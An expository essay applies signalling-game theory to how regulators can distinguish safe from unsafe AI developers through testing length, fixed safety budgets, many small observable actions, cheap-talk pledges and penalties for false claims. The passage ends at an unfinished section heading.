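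If testing has a maximum length, Cho and Sobel work out the outcome by starting with the lowest type, which chooses between revealing itself and joining all the higher types at the maximum. If it reveals itself, the next type faces the same choice, and so on. Once one type joins, every type above it does too. A type can also split, with some members revealing themselves and the rest joining.

Such a split produced the partial separation in the example with a 3-week cap, where a third of unsafe developers imitated the safe ones. This outcome passes D1. Unsafe developers get a payoff of 0 and safe ones get 6, so an unexpected 2 weeks of testing would need a reward of 6 to attract an unsafe developer and 8 to attract a safe one. For any test shorter than 3 weeks, the unsafe developer needs the smaller reward. The regulator therefore treats a shorter test as a sign that the developer is unsafe,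 and no developer gains by choosing one. A safe developer would prefer to distinguish itself from imitators with a longer test, but the cap prevents this.

Continuity sounds like a technicality, but real regulatory schemes often lack it. Cho and Sobel give an example with only two possible signals in which three different equilibria pass D1. The same happens in the running example if the only test available lasts 8 weeks:

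- Everyone skips the test and gets 6.
- Safe developers take the test and keep 4, while unsafe ones get nothing.
- Half of the safe developers take the test, and the other half skip it along with the unsafe ones. Safe developers get 4 either way.

A safe developer that skips the test in the first case can't use a shorter test to distinguish itself from an unsafe one, so D1 gives the regulator no reason to expect one outcome over another.

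A regulator's response can also be all-or-nothing. Suppose it clears a model for release whenever the developer is more likely than not to be safe, and clearance is worth 12 to the developer. If 60% of developers are safe, any amount of testing up to 4 weeks can become a standard that both safe and unsafe developers meet. A safe developer has no reason to test more, since it already gets clearance, and neither type tests less, because under D1 the regulator would conclude that a developer who fell short was unsafe. Release decisions look more like this than like a sliding scale of trust, so a regulator making them should not expect competition between developers to reveal which are safe.

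### When nine developers in ten are safe

Both refinements give a strange answer when nearly every developer is safe. With a prior of 90%, each developer gets 10.8 if nobody tests. Under the least-cost separation, safe developers get 8 and unsafe ones get nothing, so both types prefer no testing. But the outcome without testing still fails the intuitive criterion. If the regulator fully trusted a developer that tested for one week, an unsafe developer would get 9 by testing, which is less than 10.8, and a safe one would get 11. The criterion therefore requires the regulator to take one week of testing as proof of safety. Safe developers then start testing, and the only outcome that survives is the one in which they test for 4 weeks.

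A safe developer would end up with 8 even if only one developer in a thousand were unsafe, but with 12 if none were. Kreps and Sobel consider this perhaps the least appealing feature of the theory. They write that in a market where 99% of used cars are good, the owners of good cars must still offer long warranties because of the other 1%. Sobel later called this feature an "unreasonable property". Cho and Sobel themselves warn that adding a tiny probability of some new type can change the predicted outcome dramatically.

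If testing is capped at 3 weeks and the prior is 90%, every developer tests for the full 3 weeks in the outcome that survives D1. Safe developers keep 7.8 and unsafe ones 1.8, although each would have 10.8 if nobody tested.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised a logical objection to the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps discussed in their own paper. The criterion treats a week of testing as if the developer had also said, "You should believe that I am safe, because an unsafe developer already has 10.8 and could only lose by doing this." But if safe developers all test for a week, the regulator will conclude that those without tests are unsafe. An unsafe developer then gets nothing without testing and 9 with it (12 minus 3 for the week of testing), so it will test too. A regulator that foresees this will keep its belief at 90% after a week of testing. The safe developer then ends up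 with 9.8, and would have done better not to test.

In *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, Zeng (2025) works through the same objection for Spence's job market. Zeng shows that the error arises because the criterion changes the belief about the unexpected signal but not the belief about the usual one, and the two beliefs can't both be right.

I don't think the objection rescues pooling in general, and its force depends on the prior.

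If the regulator's prior that a developer is safe is one half, a safe developer in an industry where no one tests can raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by testing for 4 weeks, which is long enough that an unsafe developer would not gain by copying it. If the prior is 90%, the same move would lower the safe developer's payoff by 2.8.

### Undefeated equilibrium

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-Based Refinements in Signalling Games*, turned this comparison into a refinement. After an unexpected signal, the regulator looks for another equilibrium in which some types send that signal. If those types prefer that equilibrium to the present one, the regulator assumes they are trying to move to it and adopts the belief it would hold there. They call an equilibrium defeated if it would not hold under that new belief.

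In the running example, safe developers test for 4 weeks under least-cost separation and keep a payoff of 8. When fewer than two thirds of developers are safe, the safe ones prefer this to pooling with no testing, so separation defeats pooling. Above two thirds, pooling defeats separation. If a developer then tests for one day when the regulator expected 4 weeks, the regulator can read this as a move to an equilibrium in which everyone tests for a day, which both types would prefer to separation. Both would do better still with no testing, and that equilibrium remains undefeated.

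This fits common sense better at a prior of 90%, and Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, found that it also predicted people's choices better than the intuitive criterion. However, Sobel notes that refinements of this kind, unlike D1, can rule out every equilibrium in some games.

The outcome developers prefer may not be best for everybody else. *Spence Revisited* (Perri, 2011) applies undefeated equilibrium to a job market in which signalling helps employers put workers in the right jobs. In one numerical case, signalling adds more to output than it costs when fewer than 40% of workers are able. Between 40% and 62.5%, able workers still signal even though signalling costs more than it adds. Above 62.5% they stop, which is efficient in that market. Stopping might not be efficient in AI, where the public has most to gain from the tests. If undefeated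 equilibrium is the better guide, a regulator that mostly trusts the industry should not wait for safe developers to volunteer for tests, because those developers are better off when nobody does.

### Can the stricter refinements be defended?

One defence of the intuitive criterion does not rely on speeches. In 1986 Kohlberg and Mertens proposed that a believable outcome should be strategically stable, which roughly means it survives any pattern of small, random mistakes by the players. Banks and Sobel, and Cho and Kreps, proved that in almost all games with finitely many types, signals and responses, an equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion is not stable. This answers the complaint that the criterion treats the payoffs of a doubtful equilibrium as secure. Kreps and Sobel add that when signals vary continuously, as weeks of testing do, the proof applies only "in spirit". Cho and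 Sobel accept that some sensible outcomes are unstable.

Mistakes can also support pooling if the regulator knows where they come from. Rasmusen modifies the education game so that one worker in a thousand gets schooling free, regardless of ability. A degree is then rare but possible, so Bayes' rule applies to it. Suppose that one AI developer in a thousand, regardless of type, goes through 3 weeks of outside testing because a large customer insists on it, and that nobody else tests. A regulator that sees such a test should not change its beliefs. With a prior of one half, a safe developer that tested on its own initiative would get the same 6 as without testing, but lose 3 to the testing. A regulator that knows why stray tests happen should rely on that knowledge before turning to any general refinement.

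Another defence is that receivers can learn what unexpected signals mean. Wolitzky describes models by Fudenberg and He and by Clark and Fudenberg in which many long-lived senders try unusual signals to see how receivers respond. Receivers learn from experience what these signals mean, so Stiglitz's objection doesn't arise. Clark and Fudenberg's model leads to a refinement that is stricter than the intuitive criterion and selects the same outcomes as D1 when all types value the receiver's responses equally, as they do in the running example. This is probably the best argument for D1, but it requires a large population with plenty of time to experiment, and there are only a few leading AI developers.

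Wolitzky also presents a model by Denti that points to a different conclusion, because the receiver must spend resources to observe signals. A regulator in this position won't spend resources to detect something that never happens, so it can't credibly threaten to punish it. Suppose every developer tests for 2 weeks because the regulator would distrust any that did less. An overworked regulator learns nothing new from the reports, so it stops reading them, and developers can then stop testing. An industry without testing is stable, because a safe developer gains nothing by testing if the regulator isn't looking, whatever the prior.

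### Newer ways to choose between equilibria

Several refinements are meant to restrict beliefs as the intuitive criterion does, but without its odd results. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) allows a group of neighbouring types to deviate together. Its test is somewhat stricter than the intuitive criterion and is designed to avoid selecting separation where it makes no sense.

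Zeng's persuasiveness criterion compares whole equilibria, as undefeated equilibrium does, but also considers what happens after the first types move. In an example Zeng takes from Mailath and colleagues, workers are worth 1, 2 or 3 to an employer and make up 35%, 20% and 45% of the population, respectively. If nobody studies, everyone earns 2.1. In another equilibrium, medium and high workers get some education and end up with 1.85 and 2.13 after its cost. High workers prefer this second equilibrium and medium workers prefer the first, so neither defeats the other. But once the high workers have left to study, an employer will assume anyone without education is a low or medium worker and pay them 1.36. Medium workers are then better off studying too. An employer who anticipates this should expect both groups to study, so the second equilibrium is more persuasive.

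Zeng proves that under conditions much like Cho and Sobel's, the most persuasive equilibrium is the one that gives the highest type the largest payoff, with ties broken by the payoff of the next type down. With two types of developer, the regulator should therefore expect the outcome that is better for the safe type, which is separation when fewer than two thirds of developers are safe and no testing otherwise. Persuasiveness can also settle cases that D1 leaves open. When the only test lasts 8 weeks and half of developers are safe, the most persuasive equilibrium is no testing, because a safe developer gets 6 without the test and 4 by taking it.

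Zeng finds that in some games with less orderly preferences, equilibria beat one another in a circle, so none is the most persuasive. The uniqueness proof also covers only equilibria without randomising, and it assumes that some signal is costly enough to deter every imitator. A 3-week cap on tests breaks that assumption and produces partial separation, in which only some unsafe developers imitate safe ones. We can still compare payoffs. Under partial separation a safe developer keeps 6, the same as it would get without testing if half of developers were safe. With the cap, safe developers are therefore better off without testing once more than half of the industry is safe, compared with two thirds when tests can be longer.

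## How does a fixed budget change the split between two signals?

A developer with two signals has to choose how much of each to use, and if its safety budget is fixed, more of one means less of the other. The budget's effect is easier to see after a simpler case, in which the regulator observes both signals and the developer can spend as much on each as it likes.

### Two visible signals and no limit on spending

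Economists studied this problem to explain expensive advertising that gives buyers almost no information about the product. *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a firm launching a product whose quality buyers can judge only by using it. The firm can signal quality through its introductory price and its spending on advertising, even if the advertisements are uninformative.

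The best mix follows from what each signal is for. A safe developer wants to make imitation unprofitable at the least cost to itself. Each unit of a signal imposes a cost on an imitator, and the safe developer has to pay its own cost to impose it. It should therefore favour the signal with the highest cost ratio:

cost ratio = unsafe type's marginal cost / safe type's marginal cost

In the running example, a week of testing costs a safe developer 1 and an unsafe one 3, a ratio of 3. Suppose developers can also publish detailed risk reports, each of which costs a safe developer 2 and an unsafe one 3, a ratio of 1.5. To deter an unsafe developer from imitating a safe one, the signals must cost the imitator 12, which is the reward. Either four weeks of testing or four reports would be enough, but the testing costs the safe developer 4 and the reports cost it 8. The safe developer therefore tests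 for four weeks and publishes no reports.

Reports become useful if testing is capped at 3 weeks. With testing alone, an imitator would still come out 3 ahead, which led to partial separation when there was only one signal. Adding a single report removes that gain. The safe developer then spends 5 and keeps 7, compared with 6 under partial separation, and the regulator can tell the types apart. Vaccari proves the same ordering for job applicants who can offer both a supervised work trial and a written application. The able applicant uses the trial up to its maximum length and adds written work only to make up a shortfall. As AI tools make writing easier to imitate, its cost ratio falls and it becomes a poorer supplement to the trial. Vaccari cites Cui and colleagues, who found that employers turned to work histories as written applications became less informative.

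A signal that uses up the same amount of either type's budget has a ratio of 1. Suppose the safe developer tests for 3 weeks and then wastes 3 more. The unsafe developer no longer gains by imitating it, but the safe developer keeps only 6, the same as under partial separation. Both outcomes pass D1, so the theory predicts what each developer will earn here, but not whether the regulator will find out which ones are safe.

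In *Advertising and limit pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1988), a firm never signals by wasting money. An established firm with low production costs wants to convince a potential rival that entering the market won't pay. It could cut its price or buy advertising that attracts no customers. A price cut hurts a high-cost firm more than a low-cost one, whereas the advertising costs both the same, so the low-cost firm cuts its price and doesn't advertise. Wasteful advertising can occur in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Bagwell and Ramey attribute the difference to early sales, which directly affect later profit in that model but not in their own.

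When advertising does attract customers, the low-cost firm uses both signals, choosing the price and advertising that would suit a firm with even lower costs and no rival to worry about. This is consistent with the cost-ratio rule, because the ratio can change as a firm pushes a signal further. A small step beyond what a firm would do anyway costs it almost nothing, so the firm does best to take a small step with every signal and stop where the ratios are equal. By analogy, a safe developer would behave like an even safer one in everything the regulator can see.

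Separation is also possible with more than two signals. Engers (1987), in *Signalling with Many Signals*, showed this for many signals and many private characteristics, given a fairly weak condition linking the marginal cost of signalling to the value of what the seller offers. Ramey (1996), in *D1 signaling equilibria with multiple signals and a continuum of types*, used that condition to extend Cho and Sobel's results on D1 to a continuous range of types.

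The rule also ranks pledges surprisingly high. A safe developer that intends to keep its pledge expects it to cost nothing, so if the regulator would catch any breach, the cost ratio is infinite. A pledge that costs 3 to break would reduce the testing needed from 4 weeks to 3. But the size of the penalty limits what a pledge can do. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit for a state that wants to deter an attack and can spend money on military exercises or stake its reputation on a promise to fight. If the largest possible reputational penalty is too small, states that would back down still promise to fight. Exercises are then better for the defending state on average if and only if it is likely enough to be a state that would back down.

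### Han and Sam's limited budget

None of the older models limits a sender's total spending. Han and Sam (2024), in *Multidimensional Signaling with a Resource Constraint*, add such a limit. In their model a worker of ability t divides resources M between two signals, m1 and m2, and employers see both:

payoff = wage − h(m2) − c(m1, t), where m1 + m2 ≤ M

The cognitive signal, m1, costs abler workers less and satisfies the single-crossing condition. The non-cognitive signal, m2, costs every worker the same. Employers pay a fixed rate for each unit of m2, and pay for m1 according to its direct value and what it leads them to believe about a worker's ability. Each further unit of m2 costs more than the last, so there is an ideal amount of it, which is the same for every worker.

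D1 alone does not produce an orderly pattern in this model, so Han and Sam also require beliefs to be "reasonable". If two workers have the same m1 and neither has used up the budget, employers must believe the same about both, whatever their m2. This is plausible because a signal that costs everybody the same gives employers no reason to think one worker is more able than another.

With both restrictions, there is a single equilibrium, and up to two thresholds divide the workers. Workers below the low threshold choose the ideal amount of m2, do more m1 the abler they are, and have resources left over. At the low threshold the resources run out, and abler workers beyond it do more m1 by cutting m2. Workers above the high threshold all put everything into m1, so employers can't tell them apart.

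The earlier example with three equally common types of developer shows how this happens. A week of testing lowers the payoffs of the unsafe, middling and safe types by 3, 2 and 1, and recognition is worth 0, 6 and 12. Developers can now also do visible safety work, such as releasing tools other companies can use. Each of the first 3 units of this work gives every type a net gain of 0.5, and further units aren't worth doing. Each week of testing or unit of safety work uses one unit of the budget.

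| Budget | Unsafe | Middling | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no testing, 3 units of work | 2 weeks, 3 units | 5 weeks, 3 units |
| 6 | no testing, 3 units of work | 2 weeks, 3 units | 4.6 weeks, 1.4 units |
| 4 | no testing, 3 units of work | 1.9 weeks, 2.1 units (about one in eight choose 4 weeks and no work) | 4 weeks, no work |

With a budget of 6, a safe developer can't do both 5 weeks of testing and 3 units of work, so it cuts the work. Every type loses the same 0.5 by giving up a unit of work, but the safe type loses the least from the week of testing that replaces it, so it is the most willing to switch. The safe developer also needs slightly less testing than before, because a middling imitator would have to give up the work too. It gains 0.4 from the reduced testing and loses 0.8 from the work it drops. Han and Sam describe the same trade-off for anyone who can choose the size of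 the budget.

The safest developers do the least of the other safety work, though they value it as much as anyone. A regulator could easily misread this as neglect and mark them down, which would penalise them for the sacrifice that distinguishes them from less safe developers.

With a budget of 4, even a safe developer that spends everything on testing can't deter all middling ones from copying it. Some copy it, which lowers the regulator's trust in developers that spend everything on testing until the other middling ones are indifferent between copying and not. Types also bunch at the maximum when there is a continuous range of them. Each type has to do a little more m1 than the one just below to stand out, and at some point on the scale that would take the whole budget. Types above that point can't do more, so they all choose the maximum. Because their average ability is well above that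 of the types just below, some of those types jump to the maximum too, leaving a range of spending that nobody chooses.

Evaluations match m1 fairly well, since a careful developer has fewer faults to repair. Hard-to-check commitments match m2 much less well. Han and Sam's employers see m2 and pay for it, whereas a regulator can't reward internal safety work that it can't see. If the regulator knew the size of the safety budget and that the developer had spent all of it on safety, it could subtract the visible spending to find the rest. But m2 also has the same cost and value for every worker, while a safe developer cares more about its unseen safety work than an unsafe one does. Because of this difference, higher spending on evaluations can be a sign of an unsafe developer.

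### When evaluations take money from unseen safety work

Suppose a developer has a safety budget of 10 and always spends all of it, either on evaluations or on unseen safety work. Moving one unit from the unseen work to evaluations costs a safe developer 2, because it cares about the work it gives up. The same move costs an unsafe developer only 0.5. The regulator sees a verified score, which for now measures exactly what it is supposed to measure. A safe developer needs one unit of spending for each point of this score, and an unsafe one needs k units because it has more to repair. For each point, then:

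safe type's cost = 2 × 1 = 2

unsafe type's cost = 0.5 × k

Each point costs the safe developer less than the unsafe one only if k is more than 4. In the running example k = 3, so an unsafe developer pays three times as much for testing as a safe one, which is enough to separate the types. It is not enough under a fixed budget, because each unit moved costs the safe developer four times as much as it costs the unsafe one.

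The limited budget can still separate safe developers from unsafe ones. At k = 3, an unsafe developer that spends everything on evaluations reaches only 10/3, or about 3.3 points. It would accept the cost of 5 for a reward of 12, but it has no money left to score higher. A safe developer can therefore prove it is safe by scoring just above 3.3, at a cost of about 6.7.

| k | Unsafe type's cost per point | Most points the unsafe type can reach | Safe type's cost of scoring just above that |
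|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | impossible |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 6.7 | 13.3, more than the reward |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

A larger reward makes separation easier when the cap is on money, because an unsafe developer that has already spent its 10 units can't spend more to win it. When the cap was on the length of the test, a larger reward attracted more imitators, because both types could complete the longest test available. With a reward of 12, separation is possible when k is above about 1.7. With a reward of 6, k has to be above 3.3, since the safe developer won't pay for more than 3 points.

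Separation at k = 3 is expensive, however, and it isn't the only possible outcome. If half of developers are safe and nobody pays for evaluations, each developer gets 6, while a safe developer that proved it was safe would keep only 5.3. Safe developers would gain from proving it only if fewer than four in nine developers were safe.

At k = 1, separation is impossible, because an unsafe developer can match any score for a quarter of the sacrifice. The regulator should also be suspicious of a developer that unexpectedly spends more on evaluations. Suppose again that nobody evaluates and everyone gets 6. A safe developer would need a reward of 8 to make one unit of evaluation worthwhile, whereas an unsafe one would need only 6.5, so under D1 the regulator should attribute the spending to the unsafe type. Above 3 units, even the intuitive criterion gives the same result, because a safe developer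 would be worse off than before even with full trust, while a fully trusted unsafe developer would gain even after spending all 10 units.

The same reasoning undermines an industry norm of spending on evaluations. If every developer spent 2 units and one cut its spending to 1, the safe type would have the most to gain from the cut, so under D1 the lower figure would count as proof of safety. Developers would keep undercutting one another until nobody paid for evaluations.

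This result assumes that evaluations are valuable to the developer only as a signal. In practice, a test may also find faults that a safe developer wants to know about. If that knowledge were worth 1.5 per unit to the safe type and nothing to the unsafe type, moving a unit into evaluations would cost each type 0.5. The cost per point would then be lower for the safe type whenever k was above 1. A regulator worried about the reversal should therefore choose tests that replace part of a careful developer's own safety work.

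### Money from outside the safety budget

The ceiling of 3.3 points disappears if developers can draw money from elsewhere. Suppose that k = 3 and that each extra unit from outside the safety budget has a cost of 1 for either type of developer. An unsafe developer would first move its own 10 units into evaluations, at a cost of 5. It could then add up to 7 outside units before its total cost reached the reward of 12. Those 17 units would buy about 5.7 points, so a score of 3.4 would no longer prove that a developer is safe.

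Safe developers can also use outside money, paying 1 for each point instead of 2 and leaving their unseen safety work alone. Separation now requires a score of 5.7, which costs the safe type 5.7, so it keeps 6.3 instead of 5.3. Outside money removes the safe type's higher cost per point as well as the ceiling, because an outside unit costs both types the same and a safe developer gets more points from it. If outside money costs more than 1.3 a unit, though, the safe developer is worse off than before, because the money isn't cheap enough to make up for the higher score it needs.

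Computing power is probably the easiest part of a safety budget to enlarge. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

The starting allocation gives capability research 50 per cent, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. Gan assumes these figures, but partly supports them with Anthropic's disclosure that safety used about 6 per cent of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. Anthropic also describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". A laboratory with these shares could triple the computing power it gives to safety research by taking 10 percentage points from customers, so it would not have to stop at a score of 3.3.

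Taking computing power from customers reduces the service they get now but delays no new model, while taking it from capability research preserves current service but delays every later model. In Gan's baseline, halving the share for capability research delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by 4.1 months. Gan then compares how much risk each source removes for each unit of service that customers lose. The result depends on the share of computing power that customers could use once that period is over. If it is more than 63.5 per cent, finishing sooner is valuable to customers and it is better to take the computing power from them; otherwise, capability research is the better source.

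Gan's risk figures are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not estimates. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed and falls to about 58 per cent if customers give up enough computing power to raise the safety share to 14.8 per cent throughout. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51 per cent for the same loss of services. A regulator should therefore consider when a developer does its safety work as well as how much it does.

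Gan's model has no signalling, because the regulator sees every use of computing power and the laboratory has no private aims. The model is still useful for comparing sacrifices. An unsafe developer racing to be first could run evaluations on computing power it would otherwise use to serve customers, without slowing down. If such developers care more about speed than safe ones do, taking computing power from capability research hurts them more, which makes it a better signal than giving up sales.

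A regulator would have trouble confirming which source a developer had used. Gan notes that outsiders can detect computing power, and cloud providers can distinguish training from serving customers, but safety research is hard to tell from capability research. Company accounts don't help much either. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's filing, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The rest combines research and model development with internal use and free users.

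Staff time is probably harder to shift than chips, which a developer can reassign quickly. An engineer who has worked on sales tools may take months to become useful at repairing dangerous behaviour in a model. Staff time may therefore limit an unsafe developer for one launch but no longer do so by the next.

### Many small signals

A developer need not sacrifice much to prove it is safe if the regulator can see enough of what it does. Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed (2023) asked in *Pervasive signaling* whether people waste more on appearances as social media makes more of their lives visible. They found that, for a broad class of cases, total waste shrinks towards zero as the number of observed actions grows.

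Their simplest example has people whose types run from 0 to 1 and who each prefer an action equal to their type. They gain in proportion to how high others believe their type to be. For each of N visible actions, they lose the square of the distance between what they do and what they prefer. When people spread their signalling evenly, each action overshoots by at most 1/(2N), so the total waste is at most:

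N × (1/(2N))² = 1/(4N)

The total distortion is 0.25 for one action and 0.0025 for a hundred. It falls because each distortion shrinks faster than the number of distortions grows.

Suppose there are two types of developer, safe and unsafe, and the regulator can see 120 routine decisions, such as how closely to monitor a launch or whether to delay it over a minor fault. The safe developer makes each decision carefully because it wants to, while copying that care costs an unsafe developer 0.1 per decision. Copying all 120 would cost 12, the whole value of the regulator's trust. The safe developer therefore proves it is safe at no extra cost, whereas the 4 weeks of testing cost it 4.

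This works only if the types prefer different actions. In another of Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed's examples, everybody would privately choose the same action, and the types differ only in how much they lose by departing from it. The total waste then stays the same however many actions are visible. Security measures that protect a company's own sales come close to this case, because safe and unsafe developers both want them. Letting the regulator see a hundred more such measures would do little to reduce the waste from signalling.

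The regulator also has to consider the whole record. Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed describe an equilibrium in which people behave naturally in every action but one and signal only through that one, so adding more actions doesn't reduce the waste. A mild restriction on beliefs, weaker than the intuitive criterion, rules this out when there are enough actions. In the equilibria that remain, waste falls at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of actions, compared with 1/N when people spread their signalling evenly. A regulator that watched a hundred decisions but based its judgment on one headline score could bring the waste back.

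Another condition is that the reward must not grow too fast as the number of visible actions rises, or the cost of signalling may not vanish. With evenly spread signalling, Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed's bound goes to zero when the reward grows more slowly than the square root of that number. If the reward grows faster than that but less than proportionally, the share of it used up by signalling still goes to zero. For AI developers, the value of early release could rise much faster than a regulator can expand the list of actions it watches.

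Finally, the general version of the result requires the cost of copying another type's preferred behaviour to add up across actions and grow without limit. Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed compare this to a lie that takes many smaller lies to maintain, and acknowledge that people might become used to lying. For an AI developer, automation is the greater danger, because if an unsafe developer could use one tool to produce convincing records of all 120 decisions, the total cost of copying would be only the price of the tool.

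Where these conditions hold, a safe developer with a fixed budget also doesn't have to take money from its safety work to prove that it is doing that work. But the regulator must be able to observe the work, and developers do much of it inside the company, where outsiders can't see it.

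## Can a commitment that nobody can check tell a regulator anything?

Suppose a developer announces that it will stop training if its next model turns out to be dangerous, but no outsider will ever learn whether the model was dangerous or whether training stopped. The announcement is cheap talk, so an unsafe developer can make it as easily as a safe one.

### Why developers would copy any persuasive wording

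The reward is still 12 times the regulator's belief that a developer is safe, and half of developers are safe. If one announcement raised that belief to 80% and another lowered it to 40%, the first would be worth 9.6 to any developer and the second 4.8, so every developer would choose the first. All the announcements that developers actually make must therefore lead to the same belief, which is 50% because half of developers are safe. More detailed or heartfelt wording doesn't help, because an unsafe developer can use it too.

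Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant, Sally, whose employer has one demanding job and one undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, the employer can believe what she says about her ability, but if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. An AI developer's claim "we are safe" is not self-signalling, because the developer wants the regulator to believe it even if it is false.

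Talk can convey more when the two sides' interests partly overlap. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender who would like a somewhat stronger response than the receiver would choose with full information. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges its private information falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

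For example, suppose developers' safety levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The regulator wants to give each developer an amount of freedom equal to its safety level, and each developer wants 0.1 more than that. Talk can then sort developers into those below 0.3 and those above it. The regulator gives each group the freedom that suits its average member, 0.15 for the lower group and 0.65 for the upper one. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so developers below 0.3 prefer to say "low" and those above prefer to say "high". No finer sorting is possible, and if each developer wanted 0.25 more than its safety level, talk would convey nothing.

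This works only because a developer can be given more freedom than it wants. A developer at 0.2 would turn down 0.65, perhaps because it fears an accident that closer supervision would prevent. In the running example, both types always want more trust, so an unsafe developer would be willing to make any exaggeration. A regulator can expect a developer to be more honest about matters where the regulator's mistakes would also hurt the developer, such as whether foreign spies are trying to steal its models.

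The intuitive criterion and D1 don't change this, because they restrict beliefs only about unexpected signals. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, points out that any cheap-talk outcome can arise with every possible message in use, so that no message is unexpected. Kartik also considers senders who back up their messages by publicly wasting money. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, this can separate types even though the waste costs every type the same, because higher types care more about getting a stronger response. With enough money to waste, every type can reveal itself, but as the available money shrinks towards zero, only the very lowest types still can. In the running example, both types value trust equally, so waste would not separate them.

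A promise about future conduct must also be what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, meaning that the speaker has a reason to keep it if the listener believes it. A pledge to pause is not self-committing, because if the regulator believes the pledge, it will scrutinize the developer less, which makes the pledge easier to break.

Pledges between rival developers come closer to passing. Suppose two laboratories get 9 each if both pause and 7 each if both race, while a laboratory that races alone gets 8 and the other gets 0. (Farrell and Rabin use these payoffs for two hunters choosing between a stag and rabbits.) Each laboratory will pause if it expects the other to, so the pledge is self-committing. It isn't self-signalling, because a laboratory that planned to race would also want its rival to pause. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in such a case,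 but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would often help.

### Unseen work and unseen promises

A promise that nobody can verify differs from secret safety work because the regulator hears the promise and has to decide whether to believe it. The regulator never observes secret work, so its belief can't depend on how much of that work the developer does.

Suppose a unit of internal safety work costs 2. For its own reasons, a safe developer finds the first three units worth the money, while an unsafe developer finds only the first worthwhile and gets nothing from the others. The regulator's reward of 12 changes neither choice, because the regulator can't see the work. A safe developer wouldn't persuade the regulator by doing a fourth unit, and it would lose something it values by dropping to two. The regulator may correctly predict that safe developers do three units and unsafe ones do one,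 but it still can't tell which type it is dealing with. So a safe developer still has reason to do its three units, even though they don't persuade the regulator.

Some unseen work has visible effects. If the second and third units prevent faults that outside testers would otherwise find, both types of developer may do them to improve their test results. A regulator can therefore increase unseen work by choosing what to test, but only work that affects the results. Other unseen work stays at the level the developer would choose anyway.

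### What a lie must cost

In practice, false claims usually carry some cost for the sender. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists several sources of this cost, including random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying records and a dislike of lying. In the model, each sender reports its type, and each further step away from the truth costs more than the last.

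Nearly every type exaggerates in this model, and the receiver allows for it. Suppose every developer overstates by 5 percentage points the share of computing power it gives to safety, and the regulator subtracts 5 from each figure. A developer that gives 20% has to report 25% to be taken at its true share, because the regulator would read an honest report as 15%. The regulator can still work out the true share when it is low, because developers with different low shares report different figures. Developers with the highest shares run out of room to exaggerate and bunch together on the top claims. Reports approach the truth as developers lose more by lying, and more types make the same inflated claims as they lose less.

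The condition for a yes-or-no claim is simpler. Suppose a developer claims to have tested every model it used internally over the past year. An unsafe developer that makes this claim falsely collects the reward. It may also save money, if the regulator requires developers that can't make the claim to run the missing tests. The lie doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ reward + money saved

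To deter a lie that earns the developer 12 and saves it nothing, a penalty of 40 needs at least a 30% chance of detection (12/40). If the developer also saves 4 by skipping tests, the chance must be at least 40% (16/40). A penalty below 12 can't deter the lie even if the regulator always catches it. A fine of 3% of turnover, the European Union's usual maximum for large developers, can't by itself deter a lie worth more than that. Early detection helps because the developer then loses the reward as well. In the first example, that lowers the required chance of detection to 23% (12/52).

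An unsafe developer that makes a pledge about the future can also choose to keep it. Suppose the pledge is to do the second and third units of internal work, which would cost an unsafe developer 4. Once the chance of detection passes 10%, the expected penalty for breaking the pledge is more than 4, so an unsafe developer that has made the pledge will keep it. Both types then pledge and do the work. The regulator can't tell them apart, but it does get the work, which may matter more. A pledge separates the types only if keeping it would cost an unsafe developer more than the reward, as a long pause might. An unsafe developer would then pledge only if it intended to break its word, and a 30% chance of detection is enough to stop it from pledging.

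Checks can also condemn the innocent. If one truthful developer in ten wrongly fails the check, a safe developer expects to lose 4 of its 12 and keep 8. That is exactly what it kept after four weeks of testing, because the check is three times as likely to catch a liar as to condemn a truthful developer, the same ratio as the two types' testing costs. When the penalty is just large enough to deter lying:

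safe developer's expected loss = reward × chance of wrongful condemnation / chance of detection

A heavier penalty raises safe developers' expected loss. At a penalty of 80, they would expect to lose 8, and above 120 they would stop making the claim. More accurate checks reduce that loss without encouraging lies.

The penalty is also awkward to enforce because the check can condemn innocent developers. If the scheme works, no unsafe developer makes the claim, so every developer that the check condemns is innocent. A regulator that understands this will be tempted to forgive them. But once developers expect forgiveness, unsafe developers again have a reason to lie.

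### When the regulator sees only part of the spending

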